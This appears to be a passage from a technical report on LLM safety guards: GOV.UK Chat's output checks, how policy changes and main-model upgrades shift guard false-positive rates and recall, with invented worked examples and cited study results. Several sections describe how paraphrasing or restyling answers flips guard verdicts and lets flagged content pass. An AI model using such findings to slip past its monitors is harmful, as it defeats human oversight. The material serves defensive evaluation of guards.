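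Whether a guard checks its rules in one call or in separate calls affects errors as well as cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guard makes a separate call for each of seven rules, and each call wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The guard would then withhold up to 7% of good answers. A single call could withhold fewer, because it makes one overall judgment. But if the model misreads the prompt, or the software can't parse its reply, all seven checks fail for that answer.

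The team left several questions for later, including the order and relative importance of the rules and how false positives would affect users. Because the pilot was closed to the public, the team accepted that the guard might miss some inappropriate answers. It also decided to show one general message for any flagged answer, without naming the broken rule.

The Government Digital Service's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) shows that Claude models were writing the answers by July 2025. It explains a change of software library and lists consequences for features and integration, but none for the guards. In October 2025, a minister told Parliament that earlier versions had tested OpenAI's models and that the current phase was evaluating Claude. The selection criteria, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), were performance, security, data protection,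 cost and government standards.

DSIT's record from the same month lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the service's only LLM and includes checking answers among its tasks. The change of provider therefore replaced both the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them. If the share of flagged answers rose or fell afterwards, either model could have been the cause. Using one model for both tasks also creates a risk of correlated errors, since the model may miss mistakes that it tends to make.

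The design had changed little by April 2026. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* still describes one LLM call that checks each answer against numbered rules. The software converts the rule numbers into names stored in a private configuration file. To investigate a fault, developers can paste the guard's prompt into Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model to explain its verdict. The explanation can suggest where the wording is unclear, but it doesn't show how often the guard is wrong.

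The service has had enough use to measure that. Its two public pilots drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. It soft-launched on 26 March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), and launched fully in the GOV.UK app in May. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports more than 15,000 questions from 7,800 users since the soft launch, or roughly 300 a day. At that volume, guards with a 1% false-positive rate would withhold about three good answers a day, few enough for the team to read every flagged answer.

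However, none of these documents gives the output guard's recall or false-positive rate, overall or for any single rule, or compares the guards before and after the move from OpenAI to Anthropic. DSIT's record states that the team used precision and recall to test its classification components, and that the output guard will "very likely" detect personal data that the patterns miss, but it gives no figures for either. The team may have made these measurements without publishing them.

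The public results measure other things. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that the accuracy of the chatbot's answers rose from 76% to 90%. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister stated in March 2026 that the October 2025 pilot had prevented every attempt to get round its safeguards. The statement doesn't give the number of attempts or cover good answers that the guards withheld.

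Outsiders can't test the guard themselves, because the Government Digital Service published GOV.UK Chat's code but kept the prompts private. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that the prompts contain inflammatory examples and would help people who want to make the system misbehave.

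## Changing one rule across linked models

The benefits assistant may explain published rules but may not give personal advice. So far, the people who label its answers have counted telling a claimant whether she meets a rule as advice. Suppose the policy changes so that the assistant may explain how the eligibility rules apply to the facts a claimant has given, but still may not tell her whether to apply.

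Take a claimant who works 14 hours a week, has £4,000 in savings and asks about the single allowance (all details are invented):

| Answer | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| "The single allowance is for people who work under 16 hours a week and have less than £6,000 in savings." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "You work 14 hours a week and have £4,000 in savings, so you meet both limits." | Forbidden | Allowed |
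| "You meet both limits, so you should apply." | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The change takes one sentence in the policy document. If the classifier also returns a category that selects the rewriter's instruction, the change affects at least nine parts of the system:

| Part | What the team has to change | What happens if it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Define "recommendation" separately from "eligibility" | People and LLM judges keep using the old meaning |
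| Word list | Remove "you qualify" and "you are eligible" | The list blocks answers that are now allowed |
| Training labels | Relabel examples that only state whether a claimant qualifies | The next retraining brings the old rule back |
| Category names | Replace "personal advice" with "recommendation" | Reports mix allowed and forbidden answers |
| Threshold | Reset it on the new set of acceptable answers | The false-positive rate moves away from its 1% target |
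| Routing table | Link the new category to an instruction | The software finds no instruction for the rewriter |
| Rewriter's instruction | Keep statements about eligibility and remove recommendations | The rewriter deletes the explanation |
| Final re-check | Install the new classifier and the judge's new prompt | The re-check rejects good rewrites |
| Test set | Relabel it and add examples close to the new line | A correct guard appears to fail |

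The main model's instructions need the same edit, or it will go on withholding the explanation.

### One missed update

Suppose the team updates everything except the re-check, which runs its own copy of the old classifier. The main model writes "You meet both limits, so you should apply." The new classifier scores this 0.88 and sends it to the rewriter, which follows its new instruction and returns:

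> You work 14 hours a week and have £4,000 in savings, so you meet both limits for the single allowance. An adviser can help you decide whether to apply.

The new policy allows this answer, but the old classifier scores it 0.74, above the threshold of 0.60. The software requests another rewrite, which scores 0.71, so the claimant receives the standard message.

The log records two failed rewrites, so the team would probably look for the fault in the rewriter, even though it followed its instruction. Restoring the old instruction would stop the failures, but claimants would lose the explanation that the new policy was meant to give them. Before the change, about 18 of the 145 flagged answers a day ended in the standard message. If 60 of the 145 concern eligibility and all of those now fail twice, the total rises to about 70. These figures are invented.

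The opposite mistake affects more answers. Suppose the team updates the re-check but leaves the old classifier at the front, and 800 answers a day now tell a claimant whether she meets a rule. If the old classifier flags 80% of them, the rewriter receives 640 extra answers a day (these figures are also invented). Most should come back intact after a two-second delay, but the rewriter could drop a savings limit or get a date wrong in any of them.

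An outdated test set can lead the team to undo the change. Suppose 70 of its 200 labelled violations only state whether a claimant qualifies. A classifier that followed the new policy perfectly would flag the other 130, so its recall on the old labels would be 65%. A team that trusted this figure might retrain the classifier until it enforced the old rule again.

One precaution is to give the policy a version number, store that number with every prompt, list, model and test set, and prevent the software from starting if the numbers don't all match. This immediately exposes any part that someone forgot to update, but it can't show whether they updated the others correctly.

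### Why fixed categories make this hard

The old classifier puts "you meet both limits" and "you should apply" in the same category, personal advice. Moving the threshold won't reliably separate them, because the team trained the classifier to give both a high score. The team has to split the category, relabel the old examples and retrain the classifier. Rereading 6,000 examples at two minutes each would take 200 hours (invented figures).

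Linked guards often use different categories from the start. If the classifier returns "personal advice" but the re-check judge uses "eligibility decision" and "recommendation", someone has to reread the answer to translate the label, because a table can't show which of the two applies.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) shows that guards with similar average scores can differ widely on individual rules. It reports each guard's F1 on 27 rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 averages 47.8% and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, averages 50.8%. But on rule 5, Llama Guard 2 scores 10.6% and LLM Guard 65.4%, while on rule 26 the scores are 68.9% and 24.7%. An operator that swapped one for the other could lose most of its protection on a single rule with hardly any change in the average. Some of LLM Guard's apparent coverage may be over-flagging, since many of its scores are close to 67%, which is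 what a guard would get by flagging everything if half the texts were violations. A new version of the same guard can differ just as much. On rule 1, the original Llama Guard scores 2.4% and Llama Guard 2 scores 78.9%.

Developers meet the same problem when they combine training data. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, converted the labels of public datasets to its own categories and used a language model to check each conversion. It relabelled the examples that failed and set the ambiguous ones aside. Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox instead kept each dataset's own categories and trained their guard to treat every category as a separate task. This preserves the original labellers' distinctions and suits a guard that must work with whatever definitions appear in its prompt.

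### Guards that take the policy as text

Nandwana and colleagues built Roblox Guard 1.0, which reads the category definitions along with the text it checks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 384,000 examples, roughly 210,000 of them from public datasets. To make the rest, they gave a language model Roblox's policy and had it write prompts meant to provoke violations. Three other models answered the prompts, and LLM judges labelled the answers. The developers also varied the order of the label, category and reasoning in the training examples so that the guard wouldn't depend on one layout.

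They tested the guard on 2,872 question–answer pairs that Roblox's red-team testers had collected and policy experts had labelled. Its F1 was 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for ShieldGemma and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. When they trained the same model without the synthetic examples, its F1 fell to 20.3%. This drop can't be mainly due to having 45% less training data, because F1 on BeaverTails, a public test set, fell only from 87.3% to 85.3%. Most of the guard's lead on Roblox's policy therefore seems to come from training on that policy, so an operator that adds an unfamiliar rule just by editing the prompt may get poor results.

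The test also provides little evidence about rare violations, since seven of its categories have five examples or fewer. On an Amazon cloud server, a typical check took about 870 milliseconds.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes, takes a policy from the operator and reasons from it before giving a verdict. OpenAI suggests it for nuanced subjects where developers have too few examples to train a classifier and can accept some delay. The benefits team is in that position on the day the rule changes, because it has no examples labeled under the new policy.

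OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety group ROOST, states that operators can update a policy at once without retraining. It recommends dividing the prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A short version of the new rule might look like this (invented):

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Return 1 if the answer breaks this policy, otherwise 0.

DEFINITIONS
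Recommendation: telling the claimant to apply, not to apply, or to wait.

VIOLATES (1)
Any recommendation, including a hint.

SAFE (0)
Stating whether the claimant's facts meet a published limit.

EXAMPLES
"You have £4,000, so you are under the savings limit." 0
"You'd be silly not to apply." 1
```

A rule's exact wording affects which behavior it covers. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to perform an operation and fails. This breaks a rule against attempting the operation, but not a rule against completing it. Similarly, a ban on "telling claimants to apply" would not cover an answer that told someone to wait until April.

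OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes priority, and aim for 400 to 600 tokens. Its guard model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but putting several policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly. *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents an earlier guard for user-written rules, found that the accuracy of Qwen3, a general model, also fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. The guard can also return the identifier of the broken rule. If a routing table uses those identifiers, renaming a rule in the prompt can break the routing.

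In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. The original gpt-oss models scored about 32%, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These figures are low partly because a text counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy. With ten policies, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each, independently, would also score about 46%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

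*SafePyramid* (2026) suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the policy. On its main score, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 23.6% with the whole policy and 52.4% when it checked one rule at a time. GPT-5.5, the best model on whole policies, scored only 54.2%. Separate calls for each rule would therefore probably help the benefits assistant, though they cost more and their false positives add up.

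### Does the verdict change with the clause?

Neither OpenAI's tests nor Roblox's change one clause of the policy and check whether the guard's verdict changes too. A guard can therefore score well on them simply because the supplied policy resembles the one it learned in training.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from the prompt, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model not specially trained as a guard, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's average accuracy by 7.4 points.

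Li and colleagues then built their own guard, also called LPG, to fix this. It reasons mostly in hidden states instead of words, which saves time, and names the broken rule along with its verdict. They avoided showing it the same list of rules twice in training. But when Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, replaced the broken rule with one that permitted the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. It still identified the relevant rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. A rule number in a log is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on that rule.

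Sadhu and colleagues also designed a test that a guard can't pass by reading only the rule or only the case. Each of its 200 sets combines two rules with two cases. For example, one rule might require an office to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days, while the cases describe records kept for 60 and 400 days:

| | Kept for 60 days | Kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
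| Delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violation | Allowed |

In each set of four rule-case combinations, each rule and each case appears once with each label, so a model needs both to predict the label. LPG had an AUROC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter LLM judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. With reasoning, it got all four combinations right in about 74% of sets.

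The reasoning result comes from only 40 sets and one prompt, so it shows little more than that the task is possible. Sadhu and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers and might do better than LPG. Their test is still close to the assistant's new rule, which requires the same kind of numerical comparison, such as checking whether £4,000 is under a £6,000 limit.

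Training on changed policies helps somewhat. *SingGuard* found that guards learn to connect familiar content with fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may have little effect. To counter this, it edited rules, for instance by adding an exemption, and relabelled the same text or image under each version. The resulting guard was 74.2% accurate when policies changed, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, but about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

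A text policy therefore saves the work of retraining only if the guard applies the new text, and the team has to test that for itself. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a suitable method for images. It judges the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. The benefits team could take 100 answers that tell a claimant whether she meets a limit and run them under the old and new policies. The results might be (invented figures):

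| Guard | Right under the new policy | Right under both policies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| B | 97 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

Guard B allows nearly all of these answers under either policy, so it looks slightly better if the team tests only the new policy, but it would be useless if the team later restored the old rule. The team also needs to test answers that both policies forbid, such as "you should apply". Otherwise a guard that reacts to any change in the prompt could pass the test.

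### Changing the action or correcting the verdict

Another approach is to keep the guards as they are and change what the software does with their results. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at IBM. Its detectors run in parallel, and each looks for one thing, such as personal data, abusive language or health advice. A central policy manager collects the results and then passes, masks or blocks the text. Operators can give it different templates for different laws, and one rule can combine several detectors. For example, a policy might allow a person's name or mildly abusive language alone but block a sentence that has both.

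If the benefits assistant had separate detectors for eligibility statements and recommendations, the rule change would take one edit in the policy manager, switching eligibility from "block" to "pass". With only a general advice detector, the manager couldn't treat the two differently. OneShield's health-advice detector shows that detecting recommendations separately is feasible. It detects explicit recommendations about what a person should do and gives other health text a different label. On a public test set, it had 86.6% precision and 88.8% recall.

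IBM has used OneShield internally since late 2023, for thousands of requests a day. OneShield also screened more than 1,200 contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project, and human reviewers confirmed possible violations in about 8% of them. The design makes it reasonable to expect that policies are easy to change, but DeLuca and colleagues report no test of a policy change.

If the operator can't replace a guard that enforces the wrong policy, it can add a wrapper that learns when to overrule it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, do this by reading the guard's own hidden state, z, at the point where it gives its verdict. Even if the verdict follows the old policy, z may contain information that is relevant to the new one. The wrapper estimates

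P(verdict is wrong) = σ(w_v · z + b_v)

and reverses the verdict if the result is above 0.5. The weights w_v and the constant b_v depend on the verdict v, because a "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing a violation and an "unsafe" one only by flagging something acceptable. Using separate weights for the two verdicts gave better agreement with the policy than shared weights in all 60 comparisons. The same estimates can also help detect changes in traffic.

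They tested the wrapper on three guards and two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, with labels from an LLM judge that applied a written policy:

| Guard and dataset | Missed violations caught | Acceptable texts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
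| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

The best result, 81%, came with a large rise in false positives. At those rates, wrongly flagged answers from the benefits assistant would rise from about 180 a day to about 880. Violations are far rarer in the assistant's traffic than in these datasets, so its team would have to refit the estimates on that traffic before using a cut-off of 0.5.

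Sandoval and Topcu also added a clause that made it a violation to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. Two of the guards had not trained on this clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall was about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the clauses they had trained on. The wrapper cut this gap to no more than 1.8 points. It also helped on WildGuardMix, but a gap remained.

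The wrapper learns from the judge's labels, including any mistakes in them. On WildGuardMix, WildGuard agreed with the human labels 98.7% of the time before correction and 95.7% afterwards. Although the wrapper has only a few thousand weights for each verdict, refitting it after every policy change requires new labels. The operator also needs access to the guard's hidden states. With only the guard's confidence score, the wrapper caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the missed violations. The tests covered only single exchanges in English and one added clause.

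While its annotators relabel the data, the benefits team can use a simpler method, which is to keep the old classifier as a filter and have an LLM judge check the answers it flags against the new policy. This works because the change makes the policy more permissive, so the old classifier is now too strict and the judge can overrule it. On the invented figures, the judge would read fewer than 800 of the 10,000 answers a day, few enough for it to reason step by step. The method would not work if the team were adding a prohibition, because the old classifier would pass the new violations without sending them to the judge.

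## What a new main model does to guards that read its text

Suppose the team behind the benefits assistant replaces the main model and leaves everything else alone. The guard classifier keeps the same weights and the same threshold of 0.60, so it would give any old answer the same score as before. But it now receives answers from a model that may write at greater length, hedge more, refuse in different words and make mistakes its predecessor never made. The results might look like this (invented examples and scores):

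| New model's habit | Example | Breaks the policy? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges its advice | "It might be worth thinking about a switch to the single allowance." | Yes | 0.38 |
| Puts the advice last | Three paragraphs of rules, then "For you, switching makes more sense." | Yes | 0.44 |
| Addresses the reader | "Here is what you should know about the savings limit." | No | 0.67 |
| Refuses differently | "You should ask an adviser, because I can't recommend a benefit." | No | 0.71 |

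The classifier gets all four wrong. In the old model's answers, "you should" usually introduced a recommendation, so the classifier could use the phrase as a shortcut. The new model uses it for harmless purposes and words its recommendations differently. Lek and colleagues argue that the usual way of training guards encourages such shortcuts and makes a guard sensitive to where the evidence appears.

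A guard can also miss part of an answer because the answer is too long. In their calibration tests, Liu and colleagues passed at most 500 tokens of each answer to the guard. If an operator used the same limit, the guard would never check the end of a longer answer, where the advice appears in the second example.

Shorter answers have the opposite problem because they leave the guard little to read except the question. When Liu and colleagues replaced every answer with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe questions and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A one-line refusal gives the guard more to read than a space does, but the question could still largely determine the verdict.

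Versions of a single vendor's model can differ in these ways. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test that gave several versions of Anthropic's Claude the same programming tasks. Haiku 3.5 added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. For one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 wrote the requested JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns. A schema check would reject an unexpected wrapper at once, so the operator would notice, but a classifier returns a score for any text, and nothing in the log shows that the text is unfamiliar.

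### How far the operating point can move

A modest change in scores can have a large effect on users. Take the gap between the guard's logits for "unsafe" and "safe", and suppose that it follows one bell curve for acceptable answers and another for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. The classifier starts with a false-positive rate of 1% and recall of 90%. If the new model's style adds the same amount to the gap for every answer, the daily results would be (invented figures):

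| Change in the gap | False-positive rate | Good answers flagged | Recall | Bad answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4% | 39 | 83% | 9 |
| None | 1.0% | 100 | 90% | 5 |
| +0.5 | 2.3% | 230 | 95% | 3 |
| +1.0 | 4.8% | 480 | 97% | 1 |

The AUROC is the same in every row, so a new threshold would restore the original operating point.

But the two groups needn't move together. If acceptable answers move up by 0.5 and violations move down by 0.5, the false-positive rate rises to 2.3% and recall falls to 83%. Raising the threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 1% would lower recall further, to 73%. No threshold can restore both rates, because the classifier now separates the groups less well.

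### Nine guards and ten main models

Liu and colleagues made an early direct measurement of this effect in 2024. They started with 602 answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, and sorted them by the model that wrote them. After dropping models with few answers, they had 540 answers from ten models and ran nine guards on them. The table shows the results for three of the guards:

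| Main model | Answers | Llama Guard, F1 | Llama Guard, calibration error | Llama Guard 3, F1 | WildGuard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 44.4% | 10.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Vicuna | 68 | 64.0% | 28.0% | 83.3% | 89.9% |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 62.7% | 26.4% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Baichuan 2 | 64 | 57.8% | 26.9% | 73.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen | 62 | 66.7% | 23.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% |
| Koala | 59 | 74.6% | 27.4% | 77.5% | 81.6% |
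| Solar | 45 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| OpenChat | 38 | 60.6% | 40.3% | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Starling | 37 | 66.7% | 46.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Zephyr | 33 | 72.7% | 38.5% | 87.7% | 94.5% |

Llama Guard's F1 ranges from 44.4% to 74.6%, and its calibration error from 10.5% to 49.4%. Llama Guard 3 is better overall, but its F1 varies just as much, from 60.0% to 91.2%.

Some of this variation is due to chance, because the groups are small. If half of Starling's 37 answers were violations, one more miss would lower a guard's F1 by about 3 points. Calibration error is even less reliable, because Liu and colleagues sorted each group's scores into 15 bins, many of which must have held only a few answers.

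A bigger complication is that F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers, which Liu and colleagues don't report for each model. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers. Llama 2 was a cautious model, so this is probably because few of its answers were harmful. That would also explain why Llama Guard had its lowest calibration error on Llama 2's answers, since a guard that confidently labels answers "safe" is usually right when most of them are safe.

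The share of violations among the answers can't explain all of the differences. If a guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, a higher share of violations always raises its F1, so a change in the share alone would move every guard's F1 in the same direction. But Llama Guard scored much higher on Koala's answers than on Solar's, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard scored higher on Solar's. Unless this is chance, at least one guard's recall or false-positive rate depended on which model wrote the answer.

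Comparing ten unrelated models is also only a proxy for upgrading a single model. It is a fair proxy for a change of vendor, such as GOV.UK Chat's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, but successive versions of one model may write much more alike than Koala and Solar do.

### Tests on newer models and guards

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels on answers from four models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one each from the Llama and Qwen families. To compare models, it uses 2,746 of the answers, selected so that each combination of model and attack has equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Differences in the proportion of harmful answers therefore can't skew the comparison. On answers to harmful questions asked without any jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with the 50%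 expected from guessing.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four guards tested, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, depending on the attack.

These low figures come from a harder set of answers than ordinary traffic. Before the human labelling, the researchers kept only answers that another automatic judge had rated harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The benefits assistant's traffic is mostly easy answers, so its classifier should do much better. The 13-point gap between the two models is more relevant, because the guard and the share of harmful answers were the same for both.

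*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as guards. They judged answers from eight main models, including successive versions of Llama (3, 3.1 and 3.3) and two versions of Mistral-7B. Adding harmless retrieved documents to the question changed a guard's verdict on an answer in 8.4% of cases on average, and the guards reacted differently to different models' answers. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

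A guard that was always wrong would never change its verdict, so verdict changes don't measure errors. The study therefore can't show whether Llama Guard 4 misses more violations in Llama 3.3's answers than in Llama 3.1's. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would keep the questions, policy and guard fixed and report recall and the false-positive rate on answers from two successive versions of the main model.

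The result from She et al. also matters to an operator that changes its search step during an upgrade. If the guard reads the retrieved guidance with the question, the upgrade changes two parts of its input, the guidance and the main model's answers. In the study, adding one document changed many verdicts, and adding more made little further difference.

### When only the wording changes

A new main model can change both the content and the wording of answers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to isolate the effect of wording by rephrasing answers without changing their meaning. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. The word "unsafe" is probably responsible. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard gave a user prompt consisting only of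 that word an 18.2% chance of being safe, compared with 75.5% for a blank prompt.

Pinneri and Louizos tested a large and a small version of three guards. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hate speech, and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. The next table gives the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. It groups the answers by the guard's first estimate of the chance that the answer was safe:

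| Guard | 25% or less | Between 25% and 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The last column is reassuring about false positives, since an answer that a guard confidently passes will nearly always still pass when reworded. But rewording could often get a confidently flagged answer past the guard, so the first column raises a concern about recall.

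The smaller guard in every family changed its verdict more often on average across the three columns, though for Granite Guardian the difference was only half a point (28.4% against 27.9%). This average weights the columns equally, but most answers in real traffic belong in the last one. Within individual columns, the larger guard changed its verdict more often in three of the nine comparisons.

A guard's size mattered more when the style changed drastically. When Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten as legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk, the smaller guard changed its verdict more often in all nine comparisons. Guards even flagged rewrites of answers they had confidently passed. The larger Llama Guard 3 flagged at least one rewrite for 6% of these answers, the larger Granite Guardian for 19% and the smaller Granite Guardian for 49%. Some of these styles are unlikely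 in a released model, but a shift towards legalese is quite possible in a service that explains regulations.

A real upgrade should change fewer verdicts than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the figures count an answer if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict, while a new main model writes only one version. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 40% of answers would be counted as changed. Second, some of the paraphrases probably did change the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close enough in meaning, although a stricter setting raised this to about 92%. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction.

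Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike. For each set of n paraphrases with safety scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a target p̂ and minimised

(1/n) × (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)

Using the average score as the target made the guards more lenient and less accurate. Choosing the target according to the spread of scores worked better. For example, if a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, so those few could not raise the others' scores.

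This training lowered the average rate of changed verdicts for all six guards. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The benefit carried over only partly to the four unfamiliar styles. Confidently flagged answers became more stable for every guard, but confidently passed answers became less stable for three of the six. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of confidently passed answers that a rewrite could get flagged rose from 19% to 27%. An operator that trains its guard this way before upgrading the main model might still see more false positives.

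### When the guard is a prompt to the main model

Some operators use the same model to write answers and to check them, as GOV.UK Chat did in October 2025. Upgrading that model also changes the checker, so the operator can no longer assume that the same text would get the same verdict as before.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured what an upgrade does to an LLM judge on a different task, grading search results. The judge reads a query and a passage and grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompt and the passages fixed and changed only the judge's model. They counted a *regression* whenever the older model gave the same grade as a human assessor and the newer one did not. One prompt asked for the grade directly, while the other had the judge rate how well the passage answered a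 set of questions, which together formed a rubric:

| Change of judge | Direct prompt | Rubric prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The regression rate with the direct prompt was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 but 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Small updates can therefore be fairly safe, and the effect of a large one depends on the prompt. Random variation explains little of these differences, because repeated runs of the Gemini judges gave almost identical overall results.

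The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all the grades. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human grade on about 58% of passages and GPT-5 Mini on about 37%, a drop of 21 points. Losing 28% of the 58% would lower agreement by only 16 points. The newer model therefore misgraded about half of the passages that the older model had graded correctly.

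An average can also hide regressions. With the rubric prompt, GPT-5 Mini agreed with human graders slightly more often than GPT-4o Mini, but its regression rate was still 11.5%.

A guard would probably show fewer regressions than this, because it usually has two labels, while the judges here had four grades and even a change from 2 to 3 counted as a regression. But the same causes could easily affect guards. For the Gemini Flash models, the most common cause with the direct prompt was that the newer judge gave too much weight to one detail (31.3% of regressions). With the rubric prompt, 18.3% of regressions came from a final score that contradicted the judge's own reasoning. Formatting errors caused 4.6% of regressions with the direct prompt, and they could also affect a guard that has to reply in a fixed form such as "False | None". Gemini 3.8 Flash made these diagnoses, and Yu and colleagues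 checked 50 of them by hand.

When the writer and the judge change together, their effects can cancel out in the figures an operator normally watches. Suppose the benefits assistant used its main model as the output guard, and the team ran the old and new judges on 10,000 answers from each model. The number of flagged answers might be (invented figures):

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
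| Old model's answers | 145 | 250 |
| New model's answers | 85 | 148 |

The team's daily report would show 145 flagged answers before the upgrade and 148 after it, because two changes nearly cancel out. Either judge flags fewer of the new model's answers, but the new judge flags about 70% more answers than the old one, whichever model wrote them. Some of those extra flags may be violations that the old judge missed, and others may be good answers that users no longer see, but the team needs labelled answers to tell which.

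The team could avoid the double change by keeping the old model as the judge, but only while the vendor still offers that version. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that vendors often update or withdraw models without notice.

### Why an upgrade may do less damage

A new main model may break the policy less often. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits assistant's violations fall from 50 a day to 20 and the classifier's recall falls from 90% to 75%. The classifier still misses 5 violations a day. But if its false-positive rate also rises from 1% to 2.3%, it flags about 230 good answers a day instead of 100.

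Newer models are not always safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared earlier and later releases from four model families on hostile prompts, some of which included images. The attack success rate fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen, but rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, although the Claude models remained the least harmful overall. GPT's increase came from prompts with images. On text-only prompts, which are more relevant to a text-only service, its rate fell by 4%.

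These figures all cover general harms, not personal advice, which a model trained to be more helpful might give more often. The team has to count violations in the new model's answers before assuming that it produces fewer.

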